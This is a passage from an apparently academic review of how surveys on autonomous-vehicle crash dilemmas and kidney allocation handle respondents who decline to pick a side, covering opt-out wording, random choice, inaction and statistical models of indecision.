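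Temporary weights could still explain some of the changes between kidney sessions, if different considerations come to mind on different days. Or a respondent's first answer in a session could be partly due to chance, and she might then make the rest match it. In both cases, a researcher who saw only one session would find a coherent ranking and could not tell that it would not last.

To test this, researchers could give people the same version of the war scenarios on two days, then apply GARP to each day's answers separately and to both days' answers combined. If people keep the same weights, the combined answers should contain few contradictions beyond those caused by slips. If they build new weights each day, each day's answers should pass on their own, but the combined answers should often fail.

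## What do people choose when they may decline to pick a side?

When a survey allows it, most people decline to choose between two potential crash victims who differ only in gender, fitness or social status. Fewer decline when one option would kill more people, and people disagree about whether age should count. How many decline also depends on how the opt-out is worded and what the car would do if they chose it. People may decline for different reasons, and a machine built for those who want fairness should differ from one built for those who are simply unsure.

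### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine could hardly detect a wish for equal treatment, because every answer on the site meant killing one group to save another. They surveyed 2,352 people in the US and the UK whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the two populations. They asked eight separate questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's factors except the choice between humans and pets, instead of showing complex crashes.

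One study randomly assigned 1,129 people to a forced choice, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 people could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both sides equally. The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. Of the people forced to choose, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose to treat men and women equally. When it was available, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

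Only 2.1% of the people who could also choose equal treatment picked a side on gender. If this group was otherwise like the group that had to pick a side, at least 85% of people would save the women when forced but choose equal treatment when allowed. The two answers are consistent if people rank equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men last, because a forced choice removes their first option and leaves them to pick their second.

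This makes it harder to treat stable answers as a sign of a firm preference. Someone with that ranking could choose to save the women every time she saw the question. A researcher would then record perfectly stable responses, and near-unanimous agreement across the group, even though hardly anyone wants a car to follow a rule of saving the women.

Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, one of which asked whether the survey had offered equal treatment as an option. That check may have removed people who overlooked that option, which would inflate the share who chose it. But even if everyone excluded from the group offered it had picked a side, roughly 80% of the group would still have chosen equal treatment of men and women.

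People might also have liked the third answer because it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore gave 843 Americans a version of that answer in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this answer for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

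In another survey, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on structural features of the crash, such as the number of people at risk and whether the car would have to swerve. The second car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9% of the votes. However, this was itself a forced choice between two cars. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but not to favour the rich could not vote for that, so the result does not show that nine in ten people oppose any use of age.

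### The Moral Machine team's reply

Replying to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) agreed that how people are asked can affect their answers. They left open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences or different parts of preferences that are still fragmented and inconsistent.

They objected mainly that the original wording unfairly favored the third answer. Two of the answers were described in terms of killing and the third only in terms of equal treatment, although the same policy could be described as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that Bigman and Gray's own rewording lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On gender, the share fell by only about five points. The wording may not account for the whole drop, because the original survey drew on two countries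 and roughly matched their populations, while the reworded one used a convenience sample of Americans from another website.

Awad and colleagues also argued that Moral Machine users could have expressed a wish for equality. Every dilemma varied at least two factors, so a user who thought cars should ignore age could have decided by another factor. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the results, but it had one of the largest effects. This shows only that age influenced users' answers, however. Gender also influenced the answers of participants who had to pick a side in Bigman and Gray's study, although nearly everyone who could choose equal treatment of men and women did so.

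The reply's most important evidence came from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and setting it in the middle meant treating them equally. No label described the middle position, so the word "kill" could not deter anyone from choosing the alternatives to it. The team analysed the settings of 585,531 users.

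On the sliders, users again showed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, younger people and pedestrians who cross legally. They most often chose the middle setting for gender, fitness, staying on course versus swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, all of which had weak effects in the dilemmas. The two methods clearly differed only on social status. Users had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas, but on the slider they most often treated high and low status equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

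The two teams disagree less than the exchange suggests. For six of the factors they both studied, the most common answers were:

| Factor | Forced choice | Third answer available | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Save more | Save more | Save more |
| Lawfulness | Save the lawful | Treat equally; after rewording, save the lawful | Save the lawful |
| Age | Save the young | Treat equally | Save the young |
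| Social status | Save high status | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Gender | Save women | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Fitness | Save the fit | Treat equally | Treat equally |

When the reworded survey is included, age is the only factor on which the slider results and the third-answer results clearly conflict. Even for age, support for equality depends on the wording. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports that it was 77.3% in Bigman and Gray's original survey and 61.1% in the reworded one.

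### How far to trust the sliders

The website started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the 13 dilemmas she had just answered. People who adjust a number from a suggested starting point often stop too soon, which psychologists call anchoring. A user who wanted equal treatment but had mostly saved the young would have found the age slider near the baby end, and might have moved it only part of the way back to the middle.

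Awad and colleagues note that more than 99% of users moved at least one slider. This offers limited reassurance, because about 99% moved the most frequently changed slider but only a third moved the least frequently changed one. The team also plotted each slider's settings using only the users who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This check excludes people who left a slider alone out of laziness, but not those who moved it too little.

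The result for status is the most convincing, because users moved the slider away from the suggested position and towards equality, even though any anchoring would have made the sliders agree with the dilemmas. The agreement on age is weaker evidence, because anchoring could have produced some of it. A version with random starting positions would show how much anchoring contributed.

The users were also more heavily self-selected than those in the main experiment. They had come to a website about whom a car should kill, finished a session and then agreed to explain their decisions. Anyone who found the exercise objectionable could have closed the page before the sliders appeared. With 585,531 users, random error is negligible, but a large sample does not correct for the absence of people who left.

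### What does "equally" mean?

A car that must hit either a man or a woman cannot follow an instruction to treat them equally. Paulo, Bigman and colleagues argue that most people who choose equal treatment want the car to be impartial. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they define impartiality as a certain kind of consideration having no influence on a decision, so an impartial car would ignore the gender of the people in front of it. The designer must still add a rule for choosing whom to hit.

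Several rules are impartial in this sense, and they can lead to very different deaths:

| Rule | A woman is in the car's path; swerving would kill a man | Three people are in its path; swerving would kill one | A mother and child are in its path; swerving left kills the child, right the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Each has even odds | Even odds of one death or three | The child, the mother or both die, with equal odds |
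| Inaction | The woman dies | Three die | Both die |
| Save the most lives | No answer | One dies | The car must swerve, but either way will do |

A car could also alternate, staying on course in one crash and swerving in the next, or it could always swerve right. Designers can also combine rules. For the mother and child, Paulo and colleagues suggest first excluding the outcome in which both die and then choosing at random between the other two.

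The table also shows why they object to the word "equality". If the car stays on course and kills the woman because she was in its path, her gender played no part, so the car acted impartially. But she and the man did not have equal chances of survival. A respondent who asks for equal treatment might accept this or find it unfair, and we cannot tell which from Bigman and Gray's surveys.

It is also hard to say what counts as a bias. Some people would call a choice impartial if it considered only morally relevant differences, and might then favour a doctor because doctors help others. Paulo and colleagues avoid this broader meaning because somebody would have to decide which differences are relevant. The majority who wanted to spare law-abiding people may have seen breaking the law as a relevant difference, since a jaywalker may be partly responsible for the danger.

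To find out whether the rule affects people's answers, Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times. Participants could always choose to kill either person, but the third option was inaction in one version, a random choice in another and alternation in the last. They chose the impartial option 68.1% of the time overall, with these averages:

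| Impartial rule on offer | Share choosing it | Dilemma | Share choosing an impartial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 76.1% | Man or woman | 89.5% |
| Random choice | 67.0% | Doctor or homeless person | 73.5% |
| Alternation | 61.1% | Child or elderly person | 41.2% |

People chose inaction more often than any other impartial rule, but no question offered two impartial rules side by side. The figures therefore measure only how often people preferred each rule to picking a victim. Someone who chose the impartial option in all three versions might still have liked chance best.

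The same people answered every version, so the 15-point gap between inaction and alternation means that some of them valued impartiality but gave it up when they disliked the rule that came with it enough.

The complaint about the missing word "kill" does not apply to the alternation option, which was worded to make clear that the car would sometimes kill one person and sometimes the other. For the average impartial share on gender to reach 89.5%, at least two thirds of participants must have chosen this option over always killing the man or always killing the woman. Pleasant wording therefore cannot explain why most people refused to discriminate by gender.

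On age, however, 58.8% of answers favoured saving the child, whereas Bigman and Gray found majorities for equality in both surveys. Even with only 102 participants, the difference is too large to be due to chance alone. Paulo and colleagues suspect that it arose because their participants were shown what the car would do, not just told that it would treat people equally. If so, many people like the idea of ignoring age until they learn that a child may die as a result.

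### Leaving the decision to chance

Random choice is the impartial rule that researchers have studied most. De Freitas and Cikara (2021) found that people were more outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular social group, even one they did not favour themselves, than by cars that killed at random. De Freitas and Cikara interpreted this as a preference for randomness. Paulo and colleagues reply that people may care only about impartiality, and may have accepted random choice because it was the only impartial option they saw.

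*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) is a harder test of people's willingness to use chance, because doing so could mean that two people lost money instead of one. Students at a German university earned about €8.70 on average by doing a tedious task. One of them then had to take away either one person's earnings or two other people's, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with even odds. The choice was hypothetical for some deciders and involved real money for others.

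The team also described two machine dilemmas to Americans. In one, a car had to kill either one pedestrian or two. In the other, an algorithm could send a specialist to only one of two Covid-19 patients: a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance.

| Dilemma | Participants | Chose to harm one, not two | Chose a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical loss of money | 52 | 55.8% | 34.6% |
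| Real loss of money | 50 | 48.0% | 46.0% |
| Self-driving car | 389 | 67.6% | 30.6% |
| Two Covid-19 patients | 372 | Not applicable | 51.1% |

In the car dilemma, a random draw kills 1.5 people on average, compared with one if the car always hits the smaller group. Nearly a third of participants still chose the random draw, which is strong evidence that some people value chance, or dislike choosing a victim, enough to accept more deaths. Most people do not, at least when the alternative clearly saves more lives.

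Bodenschatz and colleagues think that real consequences make a random draw more appealing, but their evidence is weak. With about 50 deciders in each condition, the 11-point difference could easily be due to chance. The contrast between the car and patient dilemmas is more striking. In the patient dilemma, where no option was clearly better, half of the participants wanted a random draw, while 32.0% would save the older patient, who was more likely to survive, and 16.9% would save the younger one.

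People do not always prefer the option they consider fairest. In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, a survey of 330 people, slightly more respondents said they preferred machines to follow ethical rules than to decide at random, but respondents saw random decisions as the most just and morally right.

### Letting the car stay on course

If people use inaction mainly to break ties, its appeal in the survey by Paulo and colleagues is consistent with the weak effect of staying on course in the Moral Machine. Respondents in the Moral Machine could also base their choices on the number and age of the victims. When two people differ only in gender and a respondent does not want gender to count, there is little besides inaction on which to base the choice.

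A study by Meder and colleagues, described in Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, found that people generally preferred a car to stay in its lane. Participants considered this a morally acceptable default even when it did not minimise the expected harm. The rule is also easy to apply, since the car needs no information about who is standing to either side.

One reason to prefer inaction is a belief that people have no right to redirect a death. Gangemi and Mancini (2013), in *Moral choices*, call this the "Do not play God" principle. In Switch, the trolley problem with the side track, participants who chose not to act said they did not want to interfere with the natural order. In a follow-up, adding an authority who reduced the character's freedom to decide led people to prefer inaction. Both studies were preliminary, and neither involved a self-driving car. An engineer has to program such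 a car in advance, so it is hard to see its staying on course as the natural order.

*Is saving lives your task or God's?* compared religious US Christians and Israeli Jews who rejected the act that would save the most lives. Some objected to acting at all, others only to causing harm directly, and their beliefs about human and divine responsibility helped to explain the difference. Religion also made inaction more appealing on Sundays to people who believed in a God who intervenes in the world. This shift suggests that the choice to opt out can itself be unstable.

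### Compromises and other ways out

All of these opt-outs keep the original dilemma and change only how the machine resolves it. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, let people choose an action outside the original dilemma. They added two courses of action to each of 307 conflicts, about half from film plots and half from situations that an AI system might face. One was a compromise that kept something of value from both original options. The other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a person or principle that neither side had considered.

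Five people judged each dilemma. This experiment and another that offered only the original options had 31 participants in total. The team treated the most common answer as the group's verdict and reviewed cases without a majority. An added option won in 188 of the 307 dilemmas (61%). Compromises won in 111 and reframed options in 77.

Added options won 61% of the dilemmas, but two of the four options were new, so random choices would have favoured an added option about half of the time. Compromises won 36%, clearly more than the 25% expected by chance, while reframed options won exactly 25%. These figures count the winning option in each dilemma, so they do not show how often individuals chose an added option.

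People seldom chose the added options in the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, the category closest to a car crash. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the results can't show how many individuals would have changed their answer. The added options were also written to ease the conflict, which may not be possible in a real emergency. For example, there is no time to bring in a new principle when a car's brakes fail, and one kidney can't go to two patients.

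Choi and colleagues also had 15 language models choose among the four options. The models picked an added option in 41% of the dilemmas where people had written the additions and in 82% of those where the language model GPT-5 had written them, compared with 60% and 62% for human participants. The two sets covered different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the difference between the models' two rates. Still, a designer who used a model to predict how often people want to avoid picking a side could be badly wrong.

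Adding an option can also change what people think of the existing ones. Di Nucci (2013), cited by Choi and colleagues, found that people became much less willing to divert the trolley onto a stranger after they had considered sacrificing themselves instead. Perhaps people think it worse to impose a sacrifice on someone else when they could make it themselves. If so, adding an answer to a survey may change people's preferences as well as reveal ones that the forced choice had hidden.

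### Why people decline

A person who declines to choose between a man and a woman may want to treat them fairly, want to avoid responsibility for a death, reject the question or not know the answer. The coin-flip option in some kidney surveys is just as ambiguous.

Bodenschatz and colleagues tried to show that fairness was the main reason deciders let the computer choose at random. Deciders were told in advance that they would learn who had lost money even if the computer chose, so they could not use the random draw to stay ignorant of the result. The researchers then asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral each choice was. Half gave the most points to the decider who used the random draw, and 45.8% gave the most to the one who took money from one person instead of two.

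This shows that many people regard chance as a moral choice, but not that the original deciders chose it for that reason. The students who awarded points had not made the decision themselves. A decider who wanted the computer to take the blame would have given the same answer as one who thought everybody deserved an equal chance, and the students might have praised both. Knowing the outcome does not remove the wish to avoid blame, because the decider could still tell herself that the computer had chosen the victim.

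People might also favor random choice out of self-interest. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems (2025)* considers it as a possible way to win over people who approve of self-sacrificing cars but would not buy one, because it would give a passenger some chance of survival instead of certain sacrifice. People who chose it for this reason would be trying to protect themselves rather than to treat everyone equally.

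People who reject the question are different again, because no rule for choosing between the victims would satisfy them. In a reader poll by the robotics website Robohub, 30% of participants said that a car should not be able to detect whether a biker was wearing a helmet. Together with those who wanted the car to decide by chance, 78% in effect did not want it to use such data. Lin, whom Robohub quotes, argues that a carmaker may still be at fault if its car has information that could have saved a life and does not use it, so it may be better not to collect the information at all.

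One Covid-19 patient was younger and the other more likely to survive, and some participants probably wanted a random draw because they were unsure which mattered more. But they might equally have objected to ranking patients by age, and they were not asked for their reasons. Telling participants that one patient would live much longer would help to separate the two groups, because those who were merely unsure should then be willing to choose, while those who object to the comparison should still decline.

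A designer should respond differently to each of these reasons. The designer can program the car to choose at random for people who want equal chances, and leave out certain sensors for people who do not want it to detect who the victims are. If respondents are unsure, researchers should give them better information or ask experts. And if respondents only want somebody else to decide, their answers cannot be used to decide what the car should do.

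## How can indecision be modelled as data?

Researchers who let people choose a coin flip can treat it as a third answer and model how likely people are to give it. McElfresh and colleagues built five such models, each based on a different reason for declining to choose, and tested them on choices between kidney patients. They found that coin flips do not behave like tied votes, but they had too little data to tell which reason applied to whom. Newer models separate people who feel torn from people who see little difference between the options, but researchers have so far tested them only on simulated respondents.

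### Counting the coin flips

How a vote treats undecided answers can change who wins. In an invented example from McElfresh and colleagues, 16 people must choose between X and Y, and X wins 10 votes to 6. When the same people may abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people abstain. If each abstention counts as half a vote for each side, Y wins 8.5 to 7.5.

Their first study tested whether real coin flips work like half votes. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed everyone the same 15 pairs of kidney patients, described by age, drinking habit and number of child dependents. One group of 62 could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to pick a patient. (An appendix gives 60 and 59, but only 62 and 60 fit the vote counts.) In each pair, the majority patient is the one with more votes.

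| Group | Votes for the majority patient | Votes for the minority patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | Not offered |

Dropping the coin flips gives the majority patients 88.7% of the remaining votes, while splitting the flips evenly gives them 77.3%. They got 83.4% in the forced-choice group, so dropping the flips overstates their lead and splitting them understates it.

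The gap also gives a rough idea of what undecided people would have chosen. If the two groups were otherwise alike, forcing the first group to choose would have given the majority patients about 776 of its 930 votes, 195 more than they received. About 71% of the 275 coin flips would therefore have become votes for the majority patient, compared with 50% if people had seen the patients as exactly equal.

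Both differences from the forced-choice result were statistically significant, but the test treated all votes as independent even though each person cast up to 15. If the correlation between one person's answers were only about 0.1, the first difference, between 88.7% and 83.4%, would be borderline significant.

The average of 71% hides large differences between pairs:

| Pair | Coin flip allowed: majority, minority, coin flips | Forced choice: majority, minority | Estimated share of coin-flippers who would pick the majority patient |
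|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22, 5, 35 | 54, 6 | 97% |
| 13 | 29, 4, 29 | 55, 5 | 96% |
| 9 | 29, 8, 25 | 43, 17 | 62% |
| 1 | 31, 5, 26 | 38, 22 | 32% |

(The published table lists two coin flips for pair 1, but the group's size and the total of 275 both require 26.)

In pair 10, more than half of the group wanted a coin flip, yet nearly all of those people would apparently have picked the same patient if forced. They seem to have had a preference that they did not want to act on, like the people in Bigman and Gray's survey who would save women only if they had to choose. In pair 1, the undecided people had no shared preference. These estimates are uncertain by 25 to 40 percentage points, and the two most extreme of the 15 pairs will look further apart than they really are. Still, they suggest that no single rule for converting coin flips into votes would suit every pair.

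A program that only had to pick the more popular patient would have made the same choices whether a researcher dropped the coin flips or split them. In each of the 15 pairs, the same patient won in both groups and would have won under either method. The fitted scores would have changed more. If a single pair had received the overall shares, the Bradley-Terry gap between the two patients would be 2.1 with the coin flips dropped, 1.2 with them split and 1.6 under forced choice. Dropping or splitting the coin flips would also change the exchange rates between features if it affected some features more than others.

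### Five reasons to decline, written as formulas

In all five models, a person has a utility for each patient, u₁ and u₂, and a threshold, λ, that affects how readily she declines. Each possible answer gets a score: S₁ for choosing the first patient, S₂ for choosing the second and S₀ for declining. The chance of each answer follows what is known as the softmax rule:

P(answer r) = exp(Sᵣ) / (exp(S₀) + exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

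An answer becomes more likely as its score rises relative to the others. Without S₀, and with the utilities as scores, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The five models differ only in how they calculate the scores:

| Model | The person tends to decline when | S₁ | S₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients are nearly equal | u₁ − u₂ | λ |
| Large difference | One patient is much better | u₁ − u₂ | 2 × gap − λ |
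| Both bad | Neither patient is good enough | u₁ | λ |
| Both good | Both patients are very deserving | u₁ | 2 × lower utility − λ |
| No clear winner | Neither patient is better on every feature | Patient 1's smallest lead on any feature | λ |

The gap is the higher utility minus the lower. A lead is negative if the patient is behind, and S₂ is S₁ with the patients swapped.

Suppose a respondent gives the first patient a utility of 2.0 and the second 1.5, and her threshold is 1. In the small-difference model, S₁ is 0.5, S₂ is −0.5 and S₀ is 1. Their exponentials are 1.65, 0.61 and 2.72, which add up to 4.97. She therefore picks the first patient with probability 0.33 and the second with probability 0.12, and declines with probability 0.55.

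The models are easier to tell apart when both patients' utilities rise by the same amount. The table below gives the chance that this respondent declines before and after both utilities rise by 1. The last model's figures assume the first patient is ahead by 1.0 on one feature and behind by 0.5 on another.

| Model | Utilities of 2.0 and 1.5 | Utilities of 3.0 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 55% | 55% |
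| Large difference | 31% | 31% |
| Both bad | 19% | 8% |
| Both good | 38% | 63% |
| No clear winner | 74% | 74% |

The invented threshold affects the levels but not the direction of change. A survey could therefore distinguish these explanations by including pairs that are equally close but differ in how deserving both patients are.

The formula for two good options does not quite match its description. With a threshold of 1 and utilities of 3.0 and 1.5, both patients exceed the threshold, so according to the description the respondent should tend to decline. But S₀ is 2 and S₁ is 3, so she will more often pick the first patient. As printed, the formula predicts that people will tend to decline when both patients are good and also fairly close in utility, so any success it has may be partly due to small differences in utility.

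Even in the small-difference model, declining to choose between two patients does not mean valuing them equally. Suppose three patients have utilities of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6, and a respondent with a threshold of 1 answers without randomness. She declines to choose between the first and second, and between the second and third, because each gap is only 0.8. But she picks the third over the first, because that gap is 1.6. If declining meant that two patients were equal, the first and third would be equal as well.

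### What undecided people do when they must choose

The same models can describe forced choices. McElfresh and colleagues assume a person first draws one of the three answers according to the softmax rule. If she draws a patient, she picks that patient. If she draws "decline", she either chooses between the patients at random or draws again until she draws a patient.

For the respondent above, choosing at random splits the 0.55 evenly between the two patients, so she picks the first with probability 0.60. Drawing again splits it in the ratio of 0.33 to 0.12, which raises that probability to 0.73. If a survey asked her the same question many times, her response stability would approach 60% if she chose at random when undecided and 73% if she drew again.

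The model mixes the two habits using a weight, q. In the text, q is the chance that an undecided person draws again, but in the printed equation it is the chance that she chooses at random. The published version has the same mismatch. The mismatch does not affect how well the models fit, since q can take any value between 0 and 1, but interpreting a fitted value requires knowing which meaning the software used.

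This rule gives a plausible result for the first study as a whole. Undecided people who chose at random would favour the majority patient 50% of the time, and those who drew again would favour that patient about as often as the decided people did (89%). The estimate of 71% is a little over halfway between these figures, so each habit would account for about half of the forced answers. For pairs 1 and 10, however, the estimates of 32% and 97% lie outside the range the rule allows. Sampling error or a difference in outlook between the people who flipped a coin and those who did not could explain both.

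### Fitting the models to individuals

For the second study, McElfresh and colleagues generated random pairs of patients aged 25 to 70 with one to five drinks and up to two dependents. Each participant compared 40 pairs. After attention checks, 132 people remained in the group that could flip a coin and 132 in the forced-choice group, which saw the same sequences of pairs.

The researchers left out 26 people who never used the coin, because there was no indecision to explain. They fitted every model to 20 of each person's answers and tested it on the other 20. For comparison, they included random guessing, a standard logit (the family that includes the Bradley-Terry model) and a small neural network.

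The table shows how many people each model fitted best. It also shows the typical probability each model gave to the answers people chose in the test half, calculated from the published medians.

| Model | Coin flip allowed: best fit for | Typical probability | Forced choice: best fit for | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 people | 43% | 26 people | 63% |
| Large difference | 11 | 41% | 31 | 63% |
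| Both bad | 8 | 41% | 1 | 57% |
| Both good | 22 | 44% | 1 | 58% |
| No clear winner | 0 | 39% | 2 | 56% |
| Standard logit | 5 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Random guessing | 1 | 33% | 6 | 50% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% | 61 | 61% |

Among people who could flip a coin, the small-difference model did best of the five, but another indecision model was the best fit for 41 people. McElfresh and colleagues concluded that different models suit different people, and that some people are undecided even when two patients are not nearly equal. The network largely memorised the answers it had seen, typically giving them a probability of 96%, but did no better than guessing on new answers from people who could flip a coin.

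The choice of model hardly affected the findings about patients' features. Under every model and in both groups, people tended to favour younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents. A designer who wants to know only the direction of these preferences therefore does not need to know why people decline to choose.

### Why the best-fit counts are weak evidence

Twenty test answers are too few to tell which model a person follows. The both-good model typically gave each answer a probability of 44%, and the small-difference model 43%, so a set of 20 answers was only about 1.5 times as likely under the first model as under the second. One unusual answer could reverse that. Even if everyone declined for the same reason, several models would each fit some people best by chance. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by simulating people who all follow one model and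 fitting all of the models to their answers.

The search for the best weights was also coarse. For the group with the coin, the computer tried 1,000 random combinations of three feature weights and a threshold, equivalent to trying five or six values of each. A model may have lost for some people because the search missed its best settings.

The forced-choice results look odd. A model in which people decline to choose when the patients differ greatly fitted as well as one in which they decline when the patients differ little. There is probably a technical reason. If undecided people draw again, the threshold drops out of the formula and the two models make identical predictions. Both become Bradley-Terry models with twice the usual gap, since S₁ − S₂ is then 2 × (u₁ − u₂). The researchers restricted each feature weight to between −1 and 1, so the doubling let these two models represent people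 as more decisive than the logit could. The both-bad and both-good models have the same number of parameters as these two but no doubled gap, and they fitted about as well as the logit.

If this explanation is right, the forced choices provide little evidence that the difference models capture hidden indecision. When people could flip a coin, the both-good model did well, and the doubling cannot explain that because this model has no doubled gap. In the same setting, the large-difference model was the best fit for only 11 people and typically did no better than the logit.

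Conflict between features may still matter, despite the poor result for the no-clear-winner model. With the values used in this survey, one patient was better on all three features in only about 13% of random pairs. The model also scores each patient by the feature on which they compare worst, and ignores how far ahead they are on the others. Someone could feel torn by conflicting features without following such a strict rule.

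All five models also leave out two motives for flipping a coin, fairness and the wish to avoid responsibility. Neither motive has to depend on how good or how similar the patients are.

### Predicting what a group will say

A hospital may care more about how often a whole group would decline to choose than about why one person does. McElfresh and colleagues tested two ways to predict a group's answers. In the first, they trained models on half of the answers from 20 people, treated as expert representatives, and predicted the other half. In the second, they trained models on half of the answers from 100 people and predicted the remaining answers of everyone in the survey.

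They also tried mixtures of models. One type combined two indecision models and used one of them for each answer. For another, they fitted a separate model to each person in the training set, then predicted a new answer using the model of a person drawn at random. The figures below are for participants who could flip a coin, and again show the typical probability given to the actual answer.

| Model | 20 representatives | Wider population |
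|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 41% | 42% |
| Both good | 42% | 39% |
| Mixture of two indecision models | 42% | 41% |
| Separate model for each person | 41% | 39% |
| Standard logit | 41% | 39% |
| Neural network | 21% | 46% |

The network did badly with 20 people and best with 100, when it had about 2,000 answers to learn from. McElfresh and colleagues write that mixtures beat single models in the wider population, but the single small-difference model was slightly ahead when the coin was available. Fitting each person separately gave no advantage over the logit there, probably because 20 answers give a noisy picture of each person.

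In the same data, answers were harder to predict when people could decline. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on everyone's first 30 answers and tested it on the last 10 in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a study mainly about language models. The network predicted 76.6% of forced choices correctly, but only 66.6% of answers when people could also choose a coin flip. Much of this drop comes from adding a third answer, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from a half to a third. By the kappa formula, with those rates as the chance agreement, the network got 53% of the way from guessing to perfect prediction for forced choices and 50% when people could decline.

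### Torn between two patients, or indifferent

A person may decline to choose between two patients because nothing important separates them, or because important considerations favour each one. The small-difference model cannot tell these cases apart, because the overall difference can be small in both. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish them by adding up the reasons for each option separately, so that opposing reasons do not cancel out.

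In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight. Let a stand for the weighted reasons in favour of patient A, and b for those in favour of patient B. Two thresholds then determine her state of mind:

- If a + b is below the first threshold, she is indifferent, because there is little reason to pick either patient.
- If a + b is high enough but the difference between a and b is less than a set fraction of a + b, she is in conflict.
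- Otherwise, she favours the patient with the stronger reasons.

Suppose her weights are 0.5 for years of life gained, 0.3 for dependents and 0.2 for drinking, and both thresholds are 0.25. Each difference between the patients is scaled from 0 to 1.

| Pair | a | b | a + b | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leads by 0.6 on years, B by 0.8 on dependents | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.06 | Conflict |
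| A leads by 0.12 on years, otherwise equal | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Indifference |
| A leads by 0.6 on years, B by 0.3 on drinking | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.24 | Favours A |

The difference is 0.06 in both of the first two pairs, but only the first is a hard choice. The model also allows for random variation in answers. With as much variation as Flanigan and Si used in their simulations, she would report conflict over the first pair 55% of the time, pick A 32% of the time and B 12%.

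If both thresholds are zero and the priorities can be judged one case at a time, this model reduces to the standard family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. A researcher who fits Bradley-Terry to forced choices therefore assumes that people never experience conflict or indifference, apart from random noise in their answers.

Flanigan and Si compare their idea of indifference to the both-bad model, but the two can give different results. A person choosing between two excellent patients with identical features would be indifferent in the newer model, because she has no reason to prefer either. In the both-bad model, she would usually pick one, because both patients are good enough.

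To show that people feel this kind of indecision, they reanalysed the 20 interviews by Keswani and colleagues. They found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20, and eight people showed these signs on at least two of the three pairs. But the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common whenever people think aloud, and some of the pairs were chosen to divide opinion. The count shows that people hesitate over such choices, but it is not a basis for estimating how many would decline to choose in a survey.

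### The cost of forcing or dropping undecided answers

Flanigan and Si then simulated people with known weights and measured how well an algorithm recovered those weights. In the first experiment, the simulated people had to choose even when undecided, and the algorithm assumed a Bradley-Terry model. It then chose among five candidates using the weights it had learned. The losses below are shares of the difference in utility between the best and worst available choices.

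| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| The candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing people to choose did little harm in typical cases, but it could lead to poor decisions in unusual ones. Favouring people like oneself was the most harmful habit because it consistently skewed the weights, whereas random choices did not.

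In the second experiment, people could report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the algorithm recovered the weights to within a total error of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices that followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and 0.34 when the algorithm dropped the undecided answers.

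Undecided answers are useful because they show roughly where the reasons balance. If someone can't choose between one more child and five more years of life, the researcher learns that person's approximate exchange rate between the two, whereas a clear choice shows only that one side outweighs the other. Letting people report conflict and indifference separately, instead of giving a single "undecided" answer, made almost no difference to the speed of learning. A survey meant to estimate weights may therefore need only one opt-out.

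These gains depend on favourable assumptions. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real respondents might opt out to save effort. The algorithm also chose each question to be as informative as possible, so the benefit could be smaller with random questions. When the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything, ideal forced choices worked better.

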